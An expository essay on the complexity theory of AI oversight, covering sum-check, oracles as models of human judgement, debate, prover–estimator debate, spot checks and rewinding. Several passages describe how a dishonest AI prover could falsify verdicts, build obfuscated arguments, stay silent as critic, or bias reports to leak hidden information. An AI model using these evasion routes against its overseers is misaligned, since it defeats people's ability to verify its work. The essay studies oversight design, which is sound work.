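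Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. Anyone with the map data could confirm its length. By June researchers had established that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units. This was already useful because it showed that a better route could save at most 69 units, less than a hundredth of one percent. It took them until 20 May 2004 to show that Helsgaun's route was the shortest. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

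Not every flaw has a short witness, even when the task is fully specified. For example, running a program can't confirm that it runs forever on a certain input, since it might stop just after the checker gives up. A commenter on Wentworth's example suggested that claims about plans may be even harder to check. Whether some actions are the first half of a strategy for taking over the world depends on how everyone else could respond, and on the replies to those responses, which makes the question resemble the chess problems in PSPACE.

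### Christiano and Wentworth on hidden flaws

Christiano builds his case for AI oversight on this asymmetry. He agrees that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem. An attacker can put all its effort into hiding one weakness, while a defender has to inspect everything. But he thinks a correct report of a problem is usually easy to confirm, so AI systems could do the searching and people could check what they find. He challenged Wentworth to produce a vulnerability that people would struggle to recognise after someone had pointed it out. Christiano had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers try to write innocent-looking code that does something malicious. He found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody explained it.

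Wentworth replied that people would mostly not notice such vulnerabilities if they existed. Even if somebody displayed one, it would be hard to verify that it was real, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence that they are rare. He offered jury trials as indirect evidence. Juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests to him that one lawyer can point out a real hole in the other's case and an average juror still can't tell.

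Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees, so if some flaws were impossible to confirm, others should take one hour, ten hours or a hundred, and people could look for those. They could also look at cases where the truth eventually becomes known. For example, if Alice says she has found a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can show she was right by attacking the system.

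I think Christiano has the better argument for fully specified tasks, apart from flaws like running forever. If a flaw is an input that makes a program break a formal rule, one run can confirm it, however devious the programmer was, provided the program runs quickly and a machine can apply the rule. Wentworth's argument is stronger where a person has to judge whether something is a flaw at all, as jurors do. Even there, the evidence from juries is weak. As another reader noted, jurors may misunderstand or ignore the criteria, and neither would show that they can't follow a good argument.

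A third commenter raised a difficulty that Christiano left unanswered in the exchange. Suppose an AI system reports a problem, people fix it, the system reports another, and so on. Each report is easy to confirm, but people ultimately want to know that no problems remain, and that claim needs separate support. An end to the reports is reassuring only to the extent that the system would have found and reported any remaining problem.

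Sum-check can supply this support in principle, if the program and its specification can be translated into a formula that is true for exactly the inputs on which the program violates the specification. The program then has no flaw if the formula has zero solutions, and a prover can convince the verifier that it has none. The difficulty is the work this would require of the prover.

### When the prover knows but cannot show it

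A prover can be certain of an answer without having a witness for it. Suppose a prover is asked whether 1541 has a divisor between 2 and 50, and has not found 23. By Fermat's little theorem, if 1541 were prime, then $2^{1540}$ would leave a remainder of 1 on division by 1541. The remainder is actually 1243, which a computer can find with about a dozen multiplications. So 1541 is not prime, and since 40 times 40 is more than 1541, it must have a divisor above 1 and below 40. The prover now knows that the answer is "yes" but cannot name a divisor.

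With a number this small, the verifier could just keep searching for factors. That search is hopeless for the product of two 1,000-digit primes, but the same kind of test still works, and the verifier can be sure of the result because it can repeat the test itself. In other cases, the verifier may have no such option.

The difficulty doesn't arise for logical formulas, because a prover that can always tell whether a formula has a solution can also find one. It sets the first variable to true and checks whether the remaining formula has a solution. If so, it keeps that value, and otherwise it switches the variable to false. It then does the same for each remaining variable, so solving a formula with 300 variables takes 300 such decisions.

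Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser, in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (1994), gave evidence that this trick does not work for all of NP. Under an unproved assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, they constructed an NP problem for which being able to decide every instance does not give an efficient way to find witnesses. Under similar assumptions, they found NP problems for which convincing a verifier interactively is harder than deciding the answer. A prover that could look up every correct answer instantly could still lack the time to prove it. Completeness means that some prover can convince the verifier, but that prover may have to be more capable than the system that produced the answer.

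In sum-check, the direct way to compute the first polynomial for a formula with 300 variables is to add up values over $2^{299}$ (about $10^{90}$) combinations. A system might know that a program has no flaw because it designed the program carefully, but it would still have no practical way to take part in the protocol.

Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum avoided this problem by restricting themselves to computations that a real prover can carry out. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes such proofs as doubly efficient, because both the honest prover and the verifier are efficient. The original method treats a computation as a circuit whose layers of simple gates turn $n$ input bits into an answer. The prover runs the circuit and claims a result. A version of sum-check then replaces the claim about the top layer with a claim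 about the layer below, and repeats this until it reaches a claim about the input, which the verifier can check directly because it has the input.

For a circuit with $d$ layers and a polynomial number of gates, the costs are

- for the verifier, time $n \cdot \mathrm{poly}(d, \log n)$, that is, the length of the input times some fixed power of $d$ and $\log n$;
- for the honest prover, time $\mathrm{poly}(n)$, so that proving the answer costs at most polynomially more than computing it.

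The circuit also needs a regular structure, so that the verifier doesn't have to read it gate by gate. Soundness still holds against provers with unlimited computing power.

How much work the verifier saves depends on the number of layers. To add up a billion numbers, a circuit can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in about 30 layers. A computation in which every step depends on the one before may need about as many layers as steps, and then checking takes the verifier about as much work as doing the computation itself. The prover's advantage is also smaller than in the earlier examples, because it solves problems in P, which the verifier could have solved with more time.

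### What is proved, and what the 2026 claims change

IP = PSPACE and the limit on a cheating prover's chances in sum-check are both theorems, and they would hold even if P equalled NP. It is still a conjecture that finding an answer is harder than checking one. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm for each NP problem could find a witness or recognise that none exists, so establishing that there is no flaw would be as quick as finding one.

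Mathematicians have come closer to proving a gap between checking and solving when the verifier can question several provers who cannot communicate with each other. The theorem MIP = NEXP, which Guan and colleagues mention, means that such a verifier can check claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long. Some of these problems are known to lie outside P, so no fast deterministic algorithm can solve them. But the verifier uses randomness, and nobody has ruled out a fast randomized algorithm that solves them without provers.

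In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper, credited to their AI models, claiming to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, in which the task is to satisfy a list of "or" conditions with at most three variables in each. It holds that the worst-case time for this task grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's algorithm counts the ways to satisfy such a list in subexponential time, which is still more than polynomial, so it would not settle P versus NP.

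A subexponential algorithm can still be too slow to be practical. The fastest known factoring method is subexponential too, and it still can't factor the product of two 1,000-digit primes in practice. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that Anthropic's paper makes no claim about solving formulas in practice.

Lean, a programming language in which computers check mathematical proofs, had accepted OpenAI's proof by the day after the model produced it. People are taking longer to check it. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are leading a review with Ryan Williams of MIT, and Enter.co quotes their warning that taking part does not certify the proof. Tamindir reports that the computer scientist Stefan Szeider expects the proof to survive but says people still have to check whether the statement proved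 in Lean matches the paper's claim. The two differ slightly, and Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version proves a weaker time bound, which still refutes the hypothesis.

Guan and colleagues say the refutations are under review, and Eurasia Review still called them claims on 3 December. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, already treats the hypothesis as refuted. If he is right, the gap between finding and checking is smaller for 3-SAT than most experts believed, but nobody has closed it. The soundness of sum-check is unaffected because it depends on how rarely two different polynomials agree, not on any problem being hard. Proof systems that rely on cryptography are at greater risk. Guan and colleagues cite another preprint that, if the refutations hold, gives a subexponential attack on the problem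 behind elliptic-curve cryptography.

A later pair of results supports the opposite conclusion. On 23 November both companies released proofs, again with Lean versions, of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP. It implies that no method built only from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix in a number of steps polynomial in $n$. Lund and colleagues first showed how to verify the permanent. If the new proofs are correct, the permanent is easy to check but provably hard to compute, at least by methods of that restricted kind. This does not prove P ≠ NP, because an ordinary algorithm can also work with the individual digits of the numbers. Aaronson writes that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the new result raised it to 96%.

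## Why do the theorems fail when human judgement is part of the task?

### A person as a black box

Suppose a company's contracts contain 10,000 clauses, and an AI system claims that the company's lawyer would accept every one of them. Nobody can write down the rule the lawyer applies, but anyone can show her a clause and ask whether she accepts it. Complexity theorists would model her as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses oracles to represent human judgement and outside databases such as the web. One of its examples is a language model that writes long legal contracts, where a person's judgement determines whether each passage is correct.

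An oracle is an idealised person who always gives the same answer to the same question and never tires. The difficulties in this section would therefore arise even with a perfectly consistent lawyer, and do not come from human error.

Irving and colleagues' $H$ also stood in for a person, but $H$ was an algorithm. Anyone with its code could translate it into polynomials and run the sum-check protocol on it, whereas an oracle provides no code to translate.

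$\mathrm{IP}^A$ is the class of problems that have interactive proofs when the prover and the verifier can both query an oracle $A$, and $\mathrm{NP}^A$ and $\mathrm{PSPACE}^A$ are the analogous classes. A result relativises if it still holds when every party can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is.

Checking a witness relativises. If the lawyer would reject some clause, a prover can name it and the verifier can confirm this by asking the lawyer one question. The half of IP = PSPACE that puts every problem with an interactive proof in PSPACE also relativises, because a computer with limited memory can still go through every possible conversation between prover and verifier, asking the oracle wherever the verifier would have. An overseer needs the other half, that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, and that half does not relativise.

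### The step of sum-check that breaks

In the alarm example, the verifier finished by working out $g(5,7,10)$ from the formula. Aaronson and Wigderson point out in *Algebrization* that the verifier uses its description of the polynomial only in this last step.

Now suppose the building has a guard, and the prover claims to know in how many of the eight situations the alarm would sound and the guard would call the police. Let $A(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ be 1 if he would call and 0 if he would not. The polynomial becomes

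$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3) = (x_1+x_2-x_1x_2)(1-x_3)\,A(x_1,x_2,x_3).$$

At the end, the verifier can still calculate that the first two factors come to 5 modulo 101, but it also needs $A(5,7,10)$. The guard knows what he would do if the door sensor had tripped ($x_1=1$) and if it had not ($x_1=0$), but a reading of 5 means nothing to him. If pressed, he might name a number, but it would be very unlikely to fit his other answers, and the check works only if all the values lie on a single low-degree polynomial.

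A suitable polynomial does exist, because exactly one polynomial with degree at most 1 in each variable agrees with all eight of the guard's verdicts. Its value at $(5,7,10)$ is a weighted sum of those verdicts, and none of the weights is zero. The verdict on $(1,1,1)$, for example, has weight $5 \times 7 \times 10 = 350$, or 47 modulo 101, so if the guard reversed that verdict, the value would change by 47. The verifier would therefore have to ask him about all eight situations to calculate the value. With 300 variables, there would be roughly $2 \times 10^{90}$ situations to ask about. The prover may know the value, but the verifier cannot trust the prover to report it correctly.

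So the known method fails. No cleverer protocol succeeds either, and the lawyer example helps show why.

### The parity of 10,000 judgements

Suppose the prover claims that the lawyer would accept an odd number of the 10,000 clauses. A company would have no use for this claim, but it makes the arithmetic simple because changing any one verdict turns an odd count into an even one.

Suppose the true total is even. A dishonest prover lists all 10,000 verdicts but falsifies one, which makes the total odd. If the verifier asks the lawyer about 100 clauses chosen at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the false verdict. For a 95% chance, the lawyer would have to judge 9,500 clauses.

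Questioning the prover about smaller and smaller groups of clauses gives the verifier no better chance of catching a lie than asking the lawyer about one clause at random. Suppose the verifier asks the prover whether the number of acceptable clauses is odd or even in the first 5,000 and in the last 5,000. If the claim about the total is false, the claim about at least one half is false too. The verifier flips a coin to choose a half, asks the prover to divide it again, and after about 14 rounds is down to one clause, the only one it has to show the lawyer. But it catches the lie only if it chooses the half containing the lie in every round, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

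No protocol with a single prover can do much better than random checks. Take any protocol in which the verifier asks the lawyer at most 100 questions and an honest prover always succeeds, and suppose the number of acceptable clauses is odd, as the prover claims. The verifier's 100 questions are spread over 10,000 clauses, so there is at least one clause that it asks about with probability at most 1%. Now suppose a second lawyer disagrees with the first only about that clause. With her, the number is even and the claim is false, but a cheating prover can behave exactly as the honest prover would have with the first lawyer. The verifier sees a difference only if it asks about that clause, so it accepts the false claim with probability at least 99%.

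The usual definition of an interactive proof is looser, since it allows the verifier to err up to a third of the time on true claims and up to a third of the time on false ones. Even then, the same argument shows that the verifier must ask about at least a third of the clauses. Assuming that the prover has limited computing power, as cryptographers often do, does not help either, because the cheating prover does no more work than the honest one.

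The AI system's original claim, that the lawyer would accept every clause, is just as fragile. Even if it is true with the first lawyer, it is false with a second who objects to a single clause. In fully specified tasks, a flaw was easy to confirm, and sum-check could in principle also prove that no flaws remained. With the lawyer, one question still confirms a flaw, but because the claim is so fragile, a lone prover can no longer give a proof that there are none that is quick to check.

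### The impossibility results

Sipser and Fortnow (1988), in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, gave the first theorem of this kind. They constructed an oracle $A$ for which

$$\mathrm{co\text{-}NP}^A \not\subseteq \mathrm{IP}^A,$$

which means that, with this oracle, some "no solution" claims have no interactive proof, however powerful the prover is. The number of answers that matter grows exponentially with the size of the problem, while the verifier has time to ask for only a polynomial number.

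Fortnow recalls in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that the two men then conjectured that some "no solution" claims also have no interactive proofs in the ordinary world, where there are no oracles. In 1989 sum-check, which Fortnow helped discover, proved them wrong. Their theorem about oracles remained true, but it meant only that proving the opposite for ordinary problems would require a technique that fails with oracles. Translating the problems into polynomials was such a technique. Fortnow reports that this was very unusual. Apart from some results on interactive proofs, all of the hundreds of results in complexity theory over nearly two decades had relativised, meaning that they also held with any oracle.

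A single awkward oracle might be a curiosity, built specially to defeat verifiers. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, showed that it is typical. They considered an oracle that settles its answer to every possible question by a fair coin flip and keeps to it afterwards. With probability 1, such an oracle satisfies both

$$\mathrm{IP}^A \neq \mathrm{PSPACE}^A \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{co\text{-}NP}^A \not\subseteq \mathrm{IP}^A.$$

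Their proof of the first statement uses parity. The problem is to decide whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the $n$-bit questions. A computer with little memory can go through all $2^n$ questions and keep track of whether the number of "yes" answers so far is odd or even, so the problem is in $\mathrm{PSPACE}^A$. A verifier that has time for only polynomially many questions faces the difficulty of the two lawyers on a much larger scale. The corresponding theorem for multiple provers who can't communicate with one another, MIP = NEXP, also fails for almost every oracle.

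Chang and colleagues also found a version of IP = PSPACE that holds for every oracle. It requires only that the verifier accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, by any margin. Their protocol repeatedly divides a computation in half, much as the verifier above divided the clauses, and always has some chance of catching a lie. But that chance can be exponentially small, so the verifier would have to run the protocol an exponential number of times to tell a true claim from a false one.

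These theorems concern exponentially many answers, but the lawyer could get through 10,000 clauses in about four working weeks at a minute each. An overseer wants to save those weeks, and may accept protection only against provers with realistic computing power. Cryptographers call a proof system with this weaker protection a succinct argument if checking takes much less work than the computation itself.

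Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that no succinct argument in the random oracle model (ROM) can verify computations that themselves query the oracle. The model is a standard setting in cryptography in which every party can query the same random oracle. The result holds even if the verifier can interact with the prover, and even if soundness is required only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues explain the reason informally. If a computation makes many queries to a random oracle and its output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer, so it saves no work.

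### Oracles with more structure

A random oracle's answer to one question gives no clue to its answer to another. Barbara and colleagues rule out a kind of succinct argument for this type of oracle, but they note that researchers have built such arguments in some other oracle models, so the type of oracle matters a great deal.

Aaronson and Wigderson studied what happens if the verifier gets more help. They let it consult a low-degree extension of the oracle, written $\tilde A$, which is a low-degree polynomial that matches $A$ on every ordinary question and also has values at points such as $(5,7,10)$. The verifier can then complete the last step of sum-check by asking for the missing value. They proved that for every oracle $A$ and every such extension,

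$$\mathrm{PSPACE}^A \subseteq \mathrm{IP}^{\tilde A}.$$

They say that a result of this form algebrises. The theorem gets round the obstacle only for someone who has the extension, and an extension is a remarkable thing to have. If it has degree at most 1 in each variable, then

$$\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} A(x) = 2^n\,\tilde A\!\left(\tfrac12,\ldots,\tfrac12\right),$$

provided the arithmetic allows division by 2. In the guard's case, one question about a situation in which every sensor is "half tripped" would reveal in how many of the eight situations he would call the police. With 300 variables, one question would add up $2 \times 10^{90}$ verdicts. No guard could answer it.

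A database is a more plausible candidate. Chen and colleagues note that a standard technique turns any database into a low-degree polynomial. In their protocol, the verifier needs to query this polynomial only once to check a computation that uses it, although the protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power. But someone trustworthy must first make the polynomial available, and a single value of it can depend on every entry in the database. For the lawyer, this would mean collecting all 10,000 of her verdicts in advance. That might be worth doing if people were going to reuse the verdicts in many later computations, but it wouldn't help with a new set of contracts.

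Human judgement is not random, though. A lawyer who accepts a clause in one contract will probably accept nearly the same clause in another. Mistakes follow patterns too. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the biases of human judges as highly correlated over time and between judges. Such regularities might help a verifier predict verdicts it has not asked for, or help a prover exploit the same blind spot repeatedly. The impossibility results don't exclude a protocol that relies on these regularities. But its designers would have to describe them precisely enough to prove soundness, and human judgement has no ready-made description as precise as "degree at most 1 in each variable". Chen and colleagues present their work on low-degree oracles as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could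 learn.

### A rule of thumb for AI safety

AISI's alignment team has a general rule, which Chen and colleagues quote, that an interactive proof result must relativise to matter for AI safety. The team's reason is that the verifiers are people, and people look like oracles. We can put questions to them but can't write them down as circuits or evaluate them at points like $(5,7,10)$. Guan and colleagues add another reason, that nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do. An oracle can also represent a powerful problem-solver, and a result that relativises will hold whatever that solver can do.

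The team call their rule a heuristic, partly because they have no exact definition of a "non-relativising result". Someone may find a useful application that breaks the rule, which the team would welcome because techniques that don't relativise are often stronger. They also consider the condition necessary but not sufficient. An oracle that everyone can consult represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of a machine's intuition, as when an AI system has a reliable hunch that it can't break down into steps for anyone to check.

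The rule also has an exception for tasks that have a stronger verifier than a person. If a formal specification determines whether an answer is right, as it does for a Sudoku or a proof written in Lean, the task involves no oracle, and sum-check and the protocols derived from it apply in full. They also apply in full when a task needs only a few human judgements and everyone knows in advance which ones, because the verifier can ask for all of them, write the answers into the formula as zeros and ones, and treat the rest as an ordinary computation.

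Much of the work that people would like to delegate to AI involves thousands of judgements. A long contract needs one for every clause, and a research report needs one for every inference that a reader has to find convincing. IP = PSPACE does not by itself show that people could check such work with little effort by questioning the system that produced it. That conclusion needs a further assumption, for example that a second prover will expose the first one's false claims, as in debate, or that the result would still hold if a few judgements were wrong.

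## Can a second prover, redundancy or rewinding restore cheap checking?

### A critic that knows where to look

A lone prover could lie about one verdict in 10,000 because the verifier did not know which clause to show the lawyer. Debate adds a second AI system that has a reason to point to that clause. One system, the proponent, defends an answer, and the other, the critic, attacks it. The judge then declares one the winner and the other the loser.

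Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that two debaters with unlimited computing power and a polynomial-time judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which they write as DEBATE = PSPACE. Chen and colleagues note that this equality holds relative to every oracle, while IP = PSPACE fails relative to some.

The proof is short. Every PSPACE problem translates into a formula whose variables are each marked "for some" or "for every". The proponent picks the values of the "for some" variables and the critic picks the others. When no variables remain, the judge evaluates the formula once. If the statement is true, the proponent has a winning choice at every turn, and if it is false, the critic does.

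Suppose the proponent claims that, for some state of the door sensor and every state of the window sensor, there is a setting of the alarm system at which the alarm would sound and the guard would call the police. The proponent picks a tripped door sensor, the critic picks a quiet window sensor, and the proponent leaves the system on. The judge works out that the alarm would sound and asks the guard whether he would call. Sum-check needed the guard's answer for a door sensor reading of 5, but the players in a debate choose only zeros and ones, so the judge's last question always describes a situation the guard could face.

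The lawyer's clauses are just as easy to debate. Suppose the proponent falsely claims that she would accept an odd number of the 10,000. The two sides repeatedly halve the set of clauses in dispute, as the verifier did with a single prover, but the critic now chooses the half instead of a coin flip. It always picks a half about which the proponent has lied. After at most 14 rounds they disagree about a single clause. The judge shows the lawyer that clause, and her answer shows that the proponent's claim about it is false.

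The critic knows the verdicts, so it doesn't have to guess which statement to dispute. It can't defeat an honest proponent, because all the proponent's statements are true and the lawyer will confirm whichever one the critic disputes.

### How much the judge has to do

In their paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same halving to any computation that consults human judgement. The proponent states what the computer's memory contained halfway through, the critic disputes one half, and they repeat this on the disputed half until a single step is left. In a variant called cross-examination, the proponent writes out the whole computation and the critic names one wrong step. The verifier reads only that step and whatever it depends on. Cross-examination also allows questions to separate copies of a debater that have no access to what the other copies have said.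 With a language model, this only requires deleting the earlier messages from its input.

The resources required depend on the number of steps $T$ and the memory $S$ needed to solve the problem, and on the length $\ell$ of a question to the human judge. The notation $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors, so $O(1)$ is a number that doesn't grow with the task.

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Questions to people |
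|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent judgement | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(S\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Consistent judgement, cross-examination | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(\ell\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Varying judgement, cross-examination | $O(K^2T\log T)$ | $O(K^2+\ell\log T)$ | $O(K^2)$ |

These bounds hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. An honest debater needs only slightly more time than it would take to solve the problem.

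The last row allows for disagreement between people by giving every question a probability that a randomly chosen person would answer "yes". The number $K$ measures how sensitive the result is to these probabilities. If each shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability that the whole computation ends in "yes" shifts by less than $K\delta$.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the critic objects, human raters look at that study, and the proponent wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

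A constant number of questions can still be very large. In the published protocol, the verifier settles such an objection by collecting $192d^2\log 100$ answers, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up. Even with $K=1$, that is about 20 million answers to a single question. A sharper analysis could presumably reduce this number a great deal, but the theorem guarantees only that it won't grow with the length of the work.

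*Debate is efficient with your time* measures something narrower, the number of bits that a judge has to read from the input and the debaters' messages. For a function $f$ of $n$ bits, the smallest number that always lets the judge decide correctly is its debate query complexity, $\mathrm{DQC}(f)$. The main result of *Debate is efficient with your time* is that

$$\mathrm{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : \mathrm{DQC}(f) \le O(\log n)\}.$$

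The class on the left is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length that may depend only on the input length $n$. So if an efficient debate can settle a problem, the judge can do so by reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$.

For a circuit with $s$ gates, the judge can settle the dispute by reading $\log_2 s + 3$ bits. The proponent writes down the value of every gate, and the critic names a gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its claimed value and its two inputs. A circuit can compute the parity of 10,000 verdicts with 9,999 gates, so the judge reads 14 bits to find the disputed gate and 3 more to check it. At most two of these bits are verdicts the lawyer has to supply.

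Any protocol requires the judge to read at least 14 bits. If a judge reads only 13, choosing each based on the earlier ones, there are fewer than $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ positions the judge could ever read, and parity depends on all 10,000 verdicts. But these bounds assume debaters with unlimited power, and they count every bit equally, even one that takes a lawyer a week to supply.

### What the second prover has to be like

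Sum-check is sound against every possible prover, whereas debate protects the judge from any dishonest prover as long as an honest one opposes it. This is a much bigger assumption than it may seem. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable AI models with the right incentives, one of which must be truthful. Irving and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2018 that their proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

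A critic fails in the clause example if it doesn't know the lawyer's verdicts, shares the proponent's mistaken view of them, or gains something by keeping quiet. These failures matter most after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues envisage people judging debates only while the models are being trained. Later the debates would run without human judges, and users would trust the proponent's output unless the critic pointed out a flaw, so the critic's silence would be the main evidence that the output is right.

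Even an honest and capable critic may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Let $N$ be the product of two different 1,000-digit primes, and suppose a dishonest proponent claims that $N$ is prime. The proponent divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of $N$ into 1,000 ranges and claims separately that each contains no divisor of $N$. The critic can use a test based on Fermat's little theorem to find that $N$ isn't prime, so it knows that one of the 1,000 claims is false. But the rules require it to say which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. A guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and even after a correct guess, the proponent can divide that range into 1,000 smaller ones.

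The proponent doesn't need to know where the divisor is either. Theorists call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, say that the problem arose naturally in experiments Beth Barnes reported in 2020. With $N$, the critic could at least present the Fermat test as its own argument, but in other disputes it may have nothing the judge can use.

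Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring the proponent to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. A critic can then find the flaw by going through the steps, which takes about as long as doing the work. The proponent could not use its argument about $N$, because it would have to write out a check of every candidate divisor.

But an honest proponent has to write everything out as well. If it submits a large change to a program, it must document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. People must also be able to check the argument, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this requirement as a key limitation, since a very powerful system may do calculations for which no such argument of reasonable length exists.

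A machine's reliable hunches are an example, and theorists can model them with a second oracle that only the provers can consult. If a proponent lies about whether a scan shows an early tumour, the critic knows, but there may be no question whose answer from a radiologist would reveal the lie.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover–estimator debate, the prover still breaks its claim into subclaims, but its opponent, called the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

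In the dispute about $N$, the estimator can say that each range has a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor. The prover wins only if it can point to a wrong probability, which it can't do reliably without knowing something about where the divisor is. Neither side can find the flaw, but this now counts against the prover.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth, with not much more computation than the prover uses. They construct this estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, so the argument works only once the prover's strategy is fixed. The protocol has two guarantees:

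- an honest prover always wins if it can break its claim into subclaims that it can solve and the argument is stable;
- an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable and obfuscated.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims have little effect on whether the main claim is true. The argument about ranges is not stable. Suppose the prover makes the same 1,000 claims about a number that is prime. All of them are true, but a dishonest estimator can give each one a probability of 99.9%. Each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing by challenging it. Yet the same estimates would also fit a number with a divisor hidden in one of the ranges, so they don't distinguish that number from a prime.

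The protocol therefore rejects some true claims, much as a cautious checker rejects programs it can't tell will halt. An honest prover needs only one stable argument, even if many unstable ones exist, so the loss is smaller than it sounds. A programmer, for example, could supply enough overlapping tests that the code would probably still be right even if a few of them proved little. But for some true claims, the prover may be unable to find a stable argument.

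An earlier version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, which introduced an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found the mistake and corrected it by using the probability of each subclaim taken alone.

All these theorems are about whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study what else the judge may learn from the debate. A debater that has to show a bridge is unsafe can choose among many true pieces of evidence. If it also wants to suggest that the owners neglected the bridge, it can favour evidence that suggests neglect.

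They analyse the debate protocol for varying judgement, in which the proponent reports a probability at every step. Suppose the proponent shifts each report up or down by a small amount $\Delta$, depending on a hidden fact unrelated to the question. If $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, with $d$ as in the caffeine example, the proponent's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation ends in "yes". The information the debate reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, until it reaches a fixed share of the total information about that fact.

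Such small shifts take effect slowly. With $K=1$, $\Delta$ must be below 1/2,400, and the theorem guarantees a substantial leak only after millions of steps. Holland and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, which lets the critic object to a bias that persists over many steps even if no single report is far enough off to challenge. A check over 256 consecutive steps can detect a shift of $1/(16d)$, though it requires more work from the verifier. An honest proponent still wins at least 60% of the time, while one that keeps up the shift wins less than 1% of the time.

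### Spot checks on robust computations

Chen and colleagues restrict the task instead of adding a second prover. They call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change.

Suppose the lawyer would accept 8,000 of the 10,000 clauses, and a dishonest prover claims that she would not accept a majority. It has to falsify at least 3,000 verdicts, or 30% of them, to support this claim. If the verifier picks 20 verdicts at random and asks the lawyer about each, the probability that it misses every false one is at most

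$$0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008,$$

or 0.08%. It would need no more checks if there were ten million clauses. In general, if a wrong output needs more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of false answers, $2/\varepsilon$ random checks all miss with probability at most $1/e^2$, or about 14%, and repeating the protocol makes this as small as one likes.

Spot checks work only if the prover can't choose its answers after it learns which ones the verifier will check. In Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocol for robust computations, the prover first records every question the computation sends to its oracle, the lawyer, with an answer to each. It commits to this list with a hash tree, a cryptographic tool that works like the locked boxes in zero-knowledge proofs and lets the prover open single entries later. The prover then proves that the computation gives the claimed output if the recorded answers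 are right. Existing proof systems can handle this step because it treats the answers as data and doesn't involve the oracle. Finally, the verifier picks entries at random, the prover opens them, and the verifier checks them by asking the lawyer the same questions.

The method also covers tasks in which later questions depend on earlier answers, such as when an AI system rewrites each rejected clause and submits the new version. The lawyer answers a number of questions proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, regardless of how many the computation involves, and the parties exchange only a constant number of messages. Because the hash tree relies on cryptography, the protocol is sound only against provers with realistic computing power.

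Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that is sound against provers with unlimited power. But if the questions come in $d$ successive levels, each depending on the answers before it, the number of questions the lawyer must answer grows roughly as $d/\varepsilon$. The verifier's work also grows with the size and depth of the computation. All of this is consistent with the impossibility results, which rely on computations where a single answer can change the output.

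### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues replace the hash tree with rewinding, which people can do to an AI system but not to a human witness. A company that runs a model on its own computers can save the model's state and restore it later. In a rewindable interactive proof, the verifier saves the prover's state once the prover has worked out its list of answers. The verifier asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. The prover can't remember the earlier question, so it can't adapt its answer, and the list is as fixed as if the prover had written it down in advance.

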